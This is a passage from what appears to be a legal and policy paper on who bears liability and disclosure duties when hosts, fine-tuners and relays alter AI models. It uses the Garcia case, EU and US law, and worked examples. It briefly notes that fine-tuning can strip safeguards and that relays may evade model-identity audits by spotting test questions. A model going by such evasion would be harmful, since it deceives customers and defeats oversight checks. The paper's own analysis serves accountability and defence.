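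In May 2025 the judge let nearly all her claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The defendants also argued that the chatbots' replies were speech protected by the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to accept that at such an early stage.

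On this reasoning, a weakened safeguard or a broken filter looks like a design defect. A hidden instruction to favour one political view is closer to an idea, so a product liability claim over it would be harder to win. The ruling has limited authority, though, because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts are free to disagree.

### Who made it

Under the directive, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts its own name on it. An integrator that sells a chatbot under its own brand is a manufacturer, even if every part came from other companies. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, so model weights probably qualify, though it is doubtful whether they count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act.

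Many developers of open weights are outside the EU, in which case the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A company that agrees to represent a foreign developer under the AI Act should check whether it is also taking on this risk.

A reseller or router that passes on an unaltered product may count only as a distributor. It then has to pay only if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person asking. A router should therefore be able to look up which host handled a given request.

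If a commercial integrator builds a hobbyist's free model into its product, the integrator, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects. The injured person can still sue the integrator, but the integrator has no one to share the cost of compensation with.

American law has a similar rule for component makers. Under the Florida cases that the judge in *Garcia* applied, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, its maker is liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and that integration made the product defective.

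Garcia alleged that engineers had first built Character.AI's underlying model at Google. The judge held that the app's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough on its own. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied specialised chips and cloud services without which the app could not exist. Together these allegations were enough for the component claim to go ahead.

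They also supported a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Routine business services don't count as substantial help, but the judge distinguished Google's services because only sophisticated customers could get them and Google had adapted them to this customer's needs.

Google denied that it had made any part of the app, in a statement quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026, before a jury had decided who was right, the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case. It gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that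 the two companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

For other suppliers, the ruling suggests that a host that offers a standard service is safer than one that helps a customer design its product. The ruling is less helpful to developers of open-weight models. Like Google, they have made technology public, but an integrator that downloads Heron 70B uses Heron itself rather than something similar.

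The company closest to the user may also be unable to pay damages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Lawyers therefore have good reason to look for a solvent defendant further up the supply chain.

### Who changed it

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer under the directive. If a product safety law already defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, that definition applies. Otherwise, a change has to meet two conditions:

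- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This test does not depend on computing power, unlike the Commission's one-third threshold for becoming the provider of a model. An hour of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusal to discuss suicide methods could easily qualify, and so could a system prompt. Ordinary quantisation is less likely to qualify, partly because a developer can foresee it. If Heron Labs assesses in advance how 4-bit quantisation affects its model, a host that makes a 4-bit copy can argue that the change was foreseen.

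A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product its modification did not affect. A company that replaced a car's brakes could use this defence if the airbag was faulty. The defence is much harder to prove for a fine-tuned model, because training can adjust all the weights at once. A fine-tuner would need test results from before and after the change to show that the original model had the same fault.

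The original developer has a matching defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own endpoint may therefore lose the defence for defects that the fine-tuning causes.

It is less clear whether publishing weights under Apache 2.0 amounts to consent, since the licence expressly permits modification. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to add-on components merely by making them technically possible or failing to forbid them. A general permission to modify goes further than failing to forbid changes, but it seems closer to that than to approving a particular change.

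In the United States, the classic statement of strict product liability, from 1965, applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In many states, a developer can therefore cite a later modification as a defence.

The AI LEAD Act would write similar rules into federal law. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies an AI system, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, and the text of the bill before the US Congress counts fine-tuning as part of a product's design. A deployer, a company that uses or operates the system, would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, according to the committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

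According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused by a substantial modification. A deployer could also ask a court to dismiss the deployer from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). An integrator would then have a financial reason to know who developed its model.

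### Whether the change caused the harm

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A user who saw only a chat window can hardly do this, and the directive eases the burden. For example, once the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The order can also require the defendant to create new documents, so a host that never kept a list of its changes may have to compile one.

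The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A further presumption, well suited to AI cases, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The injured person then only has to show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and its best evidence would be signed records of the weights, prompt and filter in use at the time, with tests of each.

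Time limits favour the injured person when changes are hidden. They have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company's identity. If nobody discloses that a fine-tuner altered the model, the three-year period for suing that fine-tuner may not start for a long time. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

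American plaintiffs have no such presumptions, but they can demand documents from the other side before trial. In California, AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) also bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers almost every intermediary that alters a model.

AB 316 does not itself create liability. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that another company was at fault. A host can therefore still blame the fine-tuner.

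### False claims about the model

An intermediary that misnames its model can break the law even if nobody is injured. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under a policy the Commission has followed since 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The Commission presumes that an express claim matters. A relay that sells "Claude Opus 5" but serves a cheaper model has made an express claim, and so has a host that misstates the precision at which it runs a model.

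A case based on silence about quantisation is weaker, because the Commission would have to show that customers reasonably took the model name alone to mean the original precision, and that the difference mattered to them.

Only the Commission can enforce that Act, so customers have to rely on state law. Florida's statute is typical. As the judge in *Garcia* set out, the plaintiff must show a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. If the claim amounts to fraud, a plaintiff in federal court must also specify which statement the defendant made, when and where, how it misled the plaintiff and what the defendant gained. The plaintiff could get most of these details from a dated notice of changes, but very few from a phrase like "industry-standard optimisations".

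The plaintiff must also have been misled personally. It was enough for Garcia to allege that her son believed the characters were real, but she did not allege that he believed a chatbot presented as a therapist was licensed. Similarly, a tenant who never heard the name of the letting agency's model would struggle to bring a claim over a false model name. The agency would have a better claim because it paid for the model, but its damages might be only the difference in price.

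A business can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, if false advertising harms its sales or reputation. An honest reseller could sue a relay that undercuts its prices with a substitute model, and a developer could sue a relay that puts the developer's name on a model it did not make.

### Who pays under the contracts

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from a legal claim. It determines which company finally bears the cost but doesn't change whom the injured person can sue. The directive forbids any contract term that limits what the injured person can recover. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can demand the full sum from any of them, and the one that pays can then claim shares from the others under national law.

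Contracts can change those shares. For example, a small software company and an integrator may agree that the integrator will not claim anything back from the company. This agreement is valid only if the company was small when it put the component on the market.

Developers' own indemnities are narrower than many customers assume. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic protected customers mainly against claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. They offered no general protection to a customer whose user was physically hurt. They also had exclusions that intermediaries can easily trigger:

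- OpenAI excluded claims where the customer had disabled or ignored its filters and safety features, or where the claim arose from altered output.
- Anthropic excluded claims arising from the customer's own modifications, or from combining the service with other companies' technology.
- Amazon excluded claims that would not have arisen if the customer had not fine-tuned the model.
- Microsoft made its copyright commitment for Azure OpenAI conditional on the customer using required safeguards, including certain filters.

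Intermediaries could therefore lose their protection through many of the changes they make. An integrator that loosens a filter to reduce false alarms may lose its copyright cover without noticing, because one employee changes the setting and another keeps the contract. Breaking the developer's usage policy can have the same effect and may let the developer end the service. Suppliers often revise these terms, so a company should keep the version it accepted and check it before making any change.

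Open weights usually come with no protection for the companies that use them. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability. A company that gives its own customers a warranty is solely responsible for it, and must indemnify the model's contributors against claims arising from it. Meta's Llama licence goes further and requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model. Such terms shift costs to companies further down the supply chain, which may know least about the weights.

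### A worked case

Suppose Linden, a fictional pharmacy chain, launches a medicines app in the EU and California in January 2027. The app uses Heron 70B, which Heron Labs released before 9 December 2026. Brightwell, a small company, has fine-tuned the model to answer more directly and sells the result. The fine-tuning also weakened a safeguard, so the model now rarely asks users what else they are taking. Castle hosts Brightwell's version and has added a filter to block dangerous doses, but the filter does not recognise many brand names.

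Brightwell and Castle told Linden only that they had "optimised" the model. Linden tells users that the app runs on Heron 70B "with all the developer's safeguards". A user asks whether she can take a branded cold remedy with her paracetamol tablets. The remedy also contains paracetamol, but the app says yes and the filter lets the reply through. She suffers liver damage. The table shows who would probably be liable, leaving aside the special rules for medical devices.

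| Company | EU directive | US state law | AI LEAD Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Labs | Unlikely. The 1985 rules apply, and the safeguard worked at release | Unlikely, because the model changed substantially after release | Not strictly liable for harm the modification caused |
| Brightwell | Yes, as maker of the altered model | Yes, as maker of a defective component or for carelessness | Yes, as a developer |
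| Castle | Probably, as maker of the filter | Possibly, as a component maker or for carelessness | Unclear whether a filter is a substantial modification |
| Linden | Yes, as maker of the app | Yes, for the app and for deception | Yes, as producer of the app |

Castle can argue that the filter made the app safer by stopping some dangerous replies from reaching users. But under the directive, a product meant to prevent harm is judged partly by whether it does so, and Linden may have launched the app only because it trusted the filter. Castle's defence would be much weaker if it had promised that the filter blocks all dangerous doses.

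Suppose a European court awards €200,000 and considers Brightwell 40 percent responsible, Linden 35 percent and Castle 25 percent. The user can collect the full amount from Linden, which can then claim €80,000 from Brightwell and €50,000 from Castle. If Linden has agreed not to claim against Brightwell, or Brightwell is bankrupt, Linden could end up paying €150,000.

In California, Linden could not argue that the model gave the bad advice by itself, but it could still present evidence that Brightwell and Castle were at fault. Linden's false statement about safeguards would support a deception claim and might also expose it to punitive damages, which courts add to punish fraud or similar misconduct.

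Suppose Brightwell had instead given Linden a proper notice: "This version seldom asks about other medicines. In our tests it missed 31 of 100 dangerous combinations. Do not use it for advice on doses." Under the directive, a component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. Brightwell could argue that Linden created the defect by using the model for advice on doses, which the notice had ruled out. The court might still find the component defective, but Brightwell would have a serious defence and a strong argument for paying a smaller share.

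The notice would help Brightwell in California too. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the state's supreme court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by adequately warning the company it sells to, if it can reasonably rely on that company to pass the warning on. Brightwell would find it harder to justify relying on Linden if it knew that Linden's app told users nothing.

If Linden passed the warning on to its users, the effect would differ between the directive and Florida law. Under the directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Linden would still be liable, though a court could reduce the award if the user was careless in ignoring it. Under the Florida cases cited in *Garcia*, a user who never read the warning, or who already knew the risk, loses a claim based on failure to warn. An honest statement would also leave her without a deception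 claim, but she could still sue over the design.

A notice also creates evidence against the company that wrote it. The user's lawyer would quote Brightwell's figure of 31 missed combinations first, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to run the test. Skipping the test is risky in the EU, because a court can order Brightwell to compile the missing evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't. Without the test, Brightwell would also be unable to show that it had warned Linden.

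## Choosing who should carry the duty and the cost

Liability law determines who pays after an altered model harms someone. A legislator who wants customers to be told of a change before any harm occurs has to decide who must tell them, and who bears the loss if nobody does. Four of the five main options place the duty on the developer, on whoever made the change, on the company that deals with the user, or on every company in the chain through its contracts. The fifth adds no new duty, on the view that existing law and independent tests are enough. Most defenders of these options were writing about dangerous capabilities or accountability in general, so their arguments apply only partly to disclosure.

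### The developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that regulators should start with the company that trained the model. There are few such companies, while those that modify models are numerous and hard to supervise. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Before release, a developer can test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. It can also vet customers who want to fine-tune, watch for forbidden changes and leave a margin of safety for the changes it expects. Several developers already do some of this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably when built into the model than when each downstream firm builds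 its own.

Another argument concerns fairness. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) objected that the draft AI Act could make customers responsible for how a model was trained if they used it for a purpose the developer had not intended. The customers could not comply, and the developer, which controlled the training and earned money from each request, would have no such duty. The final Act partly meets this objection by requiring the original provider to hand over documentation.

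The main difficulty is that developers cannot foresee every change. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the cheap improvements tested raised a model's scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. They also cite an experiment showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. A developer that had to answer for all this might forbid all modification, store customers' conversations to police them, or charge more. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a liable developer can easily pass the cost to downstream firms through higher access fees.

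The case for placing the duty on the developer is even weaker for disclosure. Heron Labs can foresee that hosts will quantise its model, but it does not know that Castle did so last Tuesday.

### Whoever makes the change

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, so that liability for a failure can fall on whoever controls the layer that failed. A downstream firm is not responsible for layers it cannot control, even if it is recorded as the owner of the finished system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would likewise divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado's 2026 law adopts a limited version of this approach, dividing responsibility between developers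 and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

Whoever makes a change is the one party certain to know about it, which is a strong reason to make that party disclose it. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could update the developer's documentation instead of writing their own, and note that up-to-date information about modifications may reduce accidental harm. But they would not impose binding duties on modifiers until there is more evidence of harm. Even then, the duties would cover only those who changed an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. Someone who made a 4-bit copy of a model or instructed it to recommend a mediator would seldom be covered.

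Williams and colleagues call verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that it may be hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. This lack of evidence is a fair reason to wait before requiring expensive safety tests but a poor one for delaying a notice requirement, since a regulator can hardly trace harm to a change that nobody recorded.

A modifier may know what it did without knowing the effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a risk can also arise from the interaction of two companies' technologies, without any single layer failing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the unclear line between a model and a system leaves it uncertain which modified models the AI Act covers. A disclosure duty could avoid that question by applying to any change that can affect an answer, at any layer of the stack.

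### The firm facing the user

A tenant who gets bad advice knows the letting agency and has probably never heard of Castle. If the agency is responsible for the whole product, the tenant has one party to complain to and the agency has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. According to the law journal Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, people have already called for strict or enterprise liability because it is hard to blame any one of many contributors. Under enterprise liability, a business pays for the harm its activity causes, even if no particular person in it was careless. EU product liability law already does something similar for physical injuries.

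However, the agency cannot see far up its supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but often nothing beyond that. The agency knows its router and may know the host, but it does not know the fine-tuner. Cobbe and colleagues warn that firms in this position may give assurances they cannot honestly give. Regulators do not see much further, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that research documenting the actual relationships between companies is still relatively underdeveloped.

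A rule that binds only the last firm can even make the product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model of two companies. The developer first raises a product's safety from zero to *a*, at a cost of *a*². The downstream firm then raises it from *a* to *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². Suppose that the product earns 4*b* and that the two split this equally. Their profits are

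developer: 2*b* − *a*²; downstream firm: 2*b* − (*b* − *a*)².

With no rule, each company does best by adding one unit of safety, for a total of 2. Suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to bring the total to 1.8. The developer can then add nothing, because it knows the downstream firm will have to supply the whole amount.

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
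|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Downstream firm must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.1, downstream firm 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The weak rule lowers safety and costs the downstream firm most of its profit, while the developer earns more than before. Rules on both companies raise safety and make both better off, because neither can leave the work to the other. This example uses invented figures and a fixed revenue split, but both effects also appear in the paper, where the companies bargain over the split.

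The result doesn't rule out full liability for the agency, which would be much stricter than a weak minimum standard. The model also assumes that a safer product earns more. That is true only if customers can tell how safe the product is, and they can't when alterations are hidden.

### Every company, through its contracts

No company can see the whole supply chain, but each knows its direct suppliers and customers. If every contract requires the supplier to report changes and to put the same term in its contracts with its own suppliers, a notice can pass from one company to the next, from the fine-tuner to the letting agency. Contracts can also bind a foreign supplier that a national regulator could not easily fine. The GSA clause works roughly this way for companies that handle government data.

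The terms could be precise. Wu and colleagues suggest that a relay should record which model the customer asked for, what the customer allowed it to do, anything the relay openly added to the request, every tool call in the reply, and how many tokens of each kind it charged for. The records should also separate what the model produced from what the relay changed afterwards.

Contract terms depend on bargaining power, though. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard terms that let large AI providers change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through it. A letting agency can't make Amazon accept a clause on quantisation, although the federal government might be able to. Without a law behind it, passing duties down the chain may make small firms liable without giving them the information that large firms hold.

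Disclosure along the chain also fails if one company doesn't pass the information on, and usually only the next company can complain. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) found a similar gap in copyright policy. The documents it studied assign duties along the chain but don't consistently specify what happens when someone fails to perform them.

### No new law

Williams and colleagues also consider leaving the rules as they are, clarifying how negligence law applies, and publishing voluntary guidance. Negligence law can deal with risks that nobody thought to regulate, and it costs a careful firm little because it applies only after harm occurs. Some of the worst conduct is already illegal. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that Washington has the tools to pursue resellers who illegally sell access to American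 models in China.

The best evidence for this position is that testing has become cheap. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts on which a model gives the same answer every time, including facts it consistently gets wrong. Other models often answer differently. The tester measures how often the genuine model departs from its own earlier answers, then checks whether the suspect endpoint departs from them significantly more often.

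Among 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. On real services, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Once the tester has built the reference, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, or about $35 a year if run weekly. In simulations, a version with two rounds of questions usually caught a relay that diverted only 15 percent of its requests.

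Fang and colleagues designed the test to ignore legitimate differences in system prompts and settings, so that it would not flag honest relays. It is therefore likely to miss the agency's instruction about its mediator. Like other tests, it can also fail if a relay detects the test questions. Independent sites now publish ratings of relays, but Wu and colleagues found that the descriptions they reviewed lack the validation data and false-alarm rates needed to treat a score as proof of a model's identity.

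Tests and contracts may be enough for a business customer worried about outright substitution. They are much less useful to someone who wants to know what instructions a model received, and of little use to a tenant who will never run a test.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists would assign the cost of an accident to the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea, from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, to AI supply chains. Disclosure can change which party is the least-cost avoider.

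Suppose the letting agency's assistant answers 10,000 questions about deposits a year, using Castle's copy of Heron 70B. Castle switches to 4-bit weights without telling anyone. The assistant then gets 300 more answers wrong a year, and each error costs a tenant €100 on average, so the yearly harm is €30,000. Three companies could each take a precaution against this harm, and for simplicity, assume that any one of the precautions would prevent all of it.

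| Company | Precaution | Yearly cost if the change is hidden | Yearly cost if Castle discloses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron Labs | Retrain the model to withstand quantisation | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Castle | Go on serving the 16-bit weights | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Letting agency | Have staff check answers | €25,000 | €5,000 |

While the change is hidden, the agency doesn't know which answers are at risk, so its staff would have to check nearly all of them. Castle can prevent the harm for €12,000, less than anyone else, which makes it the least-cost avoider. Suppose Castle spends €1,000 on tests and a notice that the 4-bit copy goes wrong mainly when it calculates interest. The agency's staff can then check only those answers, for €5,000. The total cost of preventing the harm falls to €6,000, and the agency becomes the least-cost avoider.

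A law could produce this result without a regulator having to know any of the figures, by making Castle pay for harm from changes it hides and the agency pay for harm from changes it knew about. Castle would rather spend €1,000 on a notice than €12,000 on hardware, and the agency would rather spend €5,000 on checks than pay €30,000 in damages. If the agency were liable for all harm and Castle could stay silent, the agency would spend €25,000 to get the same result.

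Castle should keep some share of the loss even if it discloses what it did. If disclosure freed it from all responsibility, Castle could keep degrading the model as long as it announced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce harm, one that faces no cost will tend to invest too little in doing so.

The number of customers also matters. If 100 firms faced the same problem, Heron Labs' €90,000 would come to €900 per firm, and the developer would be the cheapest party even after disclosure. This is the best economic argument for making developers responsible for common, foreseeable changes. It doesn't apply to a change that only one customer's host has made.

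### Small firms and useful safety changes

Each rule burdens small firms differently. Under a rule on developers, small firms may pay higher fees and lose permission to modify models. A rule on modifiers requires them to do paperwork, and a rule on the firm facing the user makes them bear the risk created by companies they have never heard of. Williams and colleagues worry that compliance costs would drive start-ups out of the market and leave it more concentrated.

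Exempting small companies from disclosure would be a mistake, though Williams and colleagues list the number of employees among the possible criteria. A relay operator in China told China Newsweek (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026) that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, roughly $300 to $700, is enough to start. Free software handles forwarding and billing. A size exemption would therefore cover many of the sellers with the least to lose from cheating. It would be better to keep the duty light for everyone, with a standard form and no notice for changes that cannot affect an answer.

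Liability can also discourage changes that make a model safer. In the pharmacy app case, Castle risked paying damages because its filter missed some dangerous doses, while a host with no filter would have been harder to sue. If whoever makes a change must pay for every failure connected with it, some hosts will leave the model alone. A duty only to disclose the filter costs much less, and it lets a careful host advertise its work. Developers who forbid modification to protect themselves would also prevent useful changes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a security firm that adapts a model to defend against attacks. So far these are arguments from incentives, and it isn't known how many safeguards liability would deter.

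### Open release

A rule that makes developers responsible for later changes to their models would affect open-weight models most. A developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot monitor or recall weights that someone has downloaded. Williams and colleagues accept that many duties on developers would be impractical for open models. *AI Watermarking* (2026) found that, among the bills it studied, every one requiring model providers to disclose AI-generated content had requirements so broad that, read literally, they might be technically impossible to meet. A cautious developer could respond by not publishing weights.

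Rules on those who modify models suit open models better than models fine-tuned through a developer's endpoint, because someone who has the weights can compare the original and altered versions directly. A customer who fine-tunes through an endpoint can test only the model's outputs.

Companies involved in open release have mostly argued for moving duties away from the original developer. In California, Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs preferred notices in documentation over a duty to terminate licences. Nvidia wanted federal obligations to follow the data. These positions serve the companies' interests, but they also reflect the limits of what a developer can know about a downloaded copy. WITNESS, speaking for people whom fabricated images can harm, wanted developers to keep the power to terminate licences. Hosts are more divided, because a rule that follows the data or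 the change puts the duty on them. BSA, whose members include large software companies, wanted the GSA clause to bind only model developers.

Regulators can also act through the sites that host models for download. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes a 2022 case in which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Within three days, the site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings about its limitations and switched off the features that let anyone run it with a click. The staff later blocked access completely, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

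Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, yet it could demand disclosure within days and remove a model whose maker was publicly known. A site can also require disclosure from an anonymous uploader, because uploading requires the site's permission. But Kilcher had openly described what he did, and a site has much less to act on when an uploader conceals a change. Blocking a model also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

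### A swapped model under the five rules

Suppose a small software company builds a coding assistant and buys access to "Claude Opus 5" from an unofficial relay at a tenth of the official price. The relay sends nearly every request to a cheaper model. The relay's operator is anonymous and lives abroad.

The price is plausible. In a security company's blog post, *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found one relay with a median discount of 97.8 percent. Another offer gave $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60. An operator interviewed by China Newsweek said that sellers whose costs are below a tenth of the official price mostly rely on illicit sources. However, low prices do not prove a swap, and neither do the failed tests at seven of the ten cheap relays that Wu and colleagues examined.

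| Rule | What happens | Does it stop the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer answers | Anthropic can close the relay's accounts, but it never sees the requests that go to another model | No |
| Whoever makes the change answers | The relay must admit the swap and pay for the harm | Only if someone can identify the operator and collect |
| The firm facing the user answers | The software company pays for bad results, so it has a reason to avoid or test the relay | Probably, if it has assets or a reputation to lose |
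| Contracts pass duties down | A wholesaler refuses to supply a relay that won't accept the terms | Only if the relay needs that wholesaler |
| Contracts and tests | A weekly audit probably exposes the swap, and the company leaves | Not at first, but soon |

The rule on developers could even make substitution more likely. If Anthropic closes the accounts the relay uses to reach the real Opus 5, the relay has more reason to supply a different model.

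Requiring the relay to disclose adds little, since a seller who lies about the model will lie in a notice too. Punishment is possible when the police can find the operator. According to China Newsweek, Shanghai police detained one relay operator for 37 days over how he had obtained access to models, not for swapping them. He said he could not afford to refund his customers.

Another operator in China told the magazine that upstream suppliers now contract only with resellers that have an internet business licence, which requires a registered company with at least a million yuan in capital. That would shut out most people who start with 5,000 yuan, but not those who buy individual subscriptions in bulk and share them among customers.

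Only the rule on the user-facing firm is likely to have prevented the purchase, and only testing is likely to have ended the swap quickly. The two also support each other, because a company that must pay for bad answers has a reason to spend $35 a year on audits. Neither protects a programmer who buys from the relay for personal use and never tests it. The relay is then the user-facing firm, and the programmer has to find it before making a claim. The relays that Wu and colleagues tested took payment by card or PayPal, so a payment company may be the only business in the chain that knows who the operator is and can stop payments to them.
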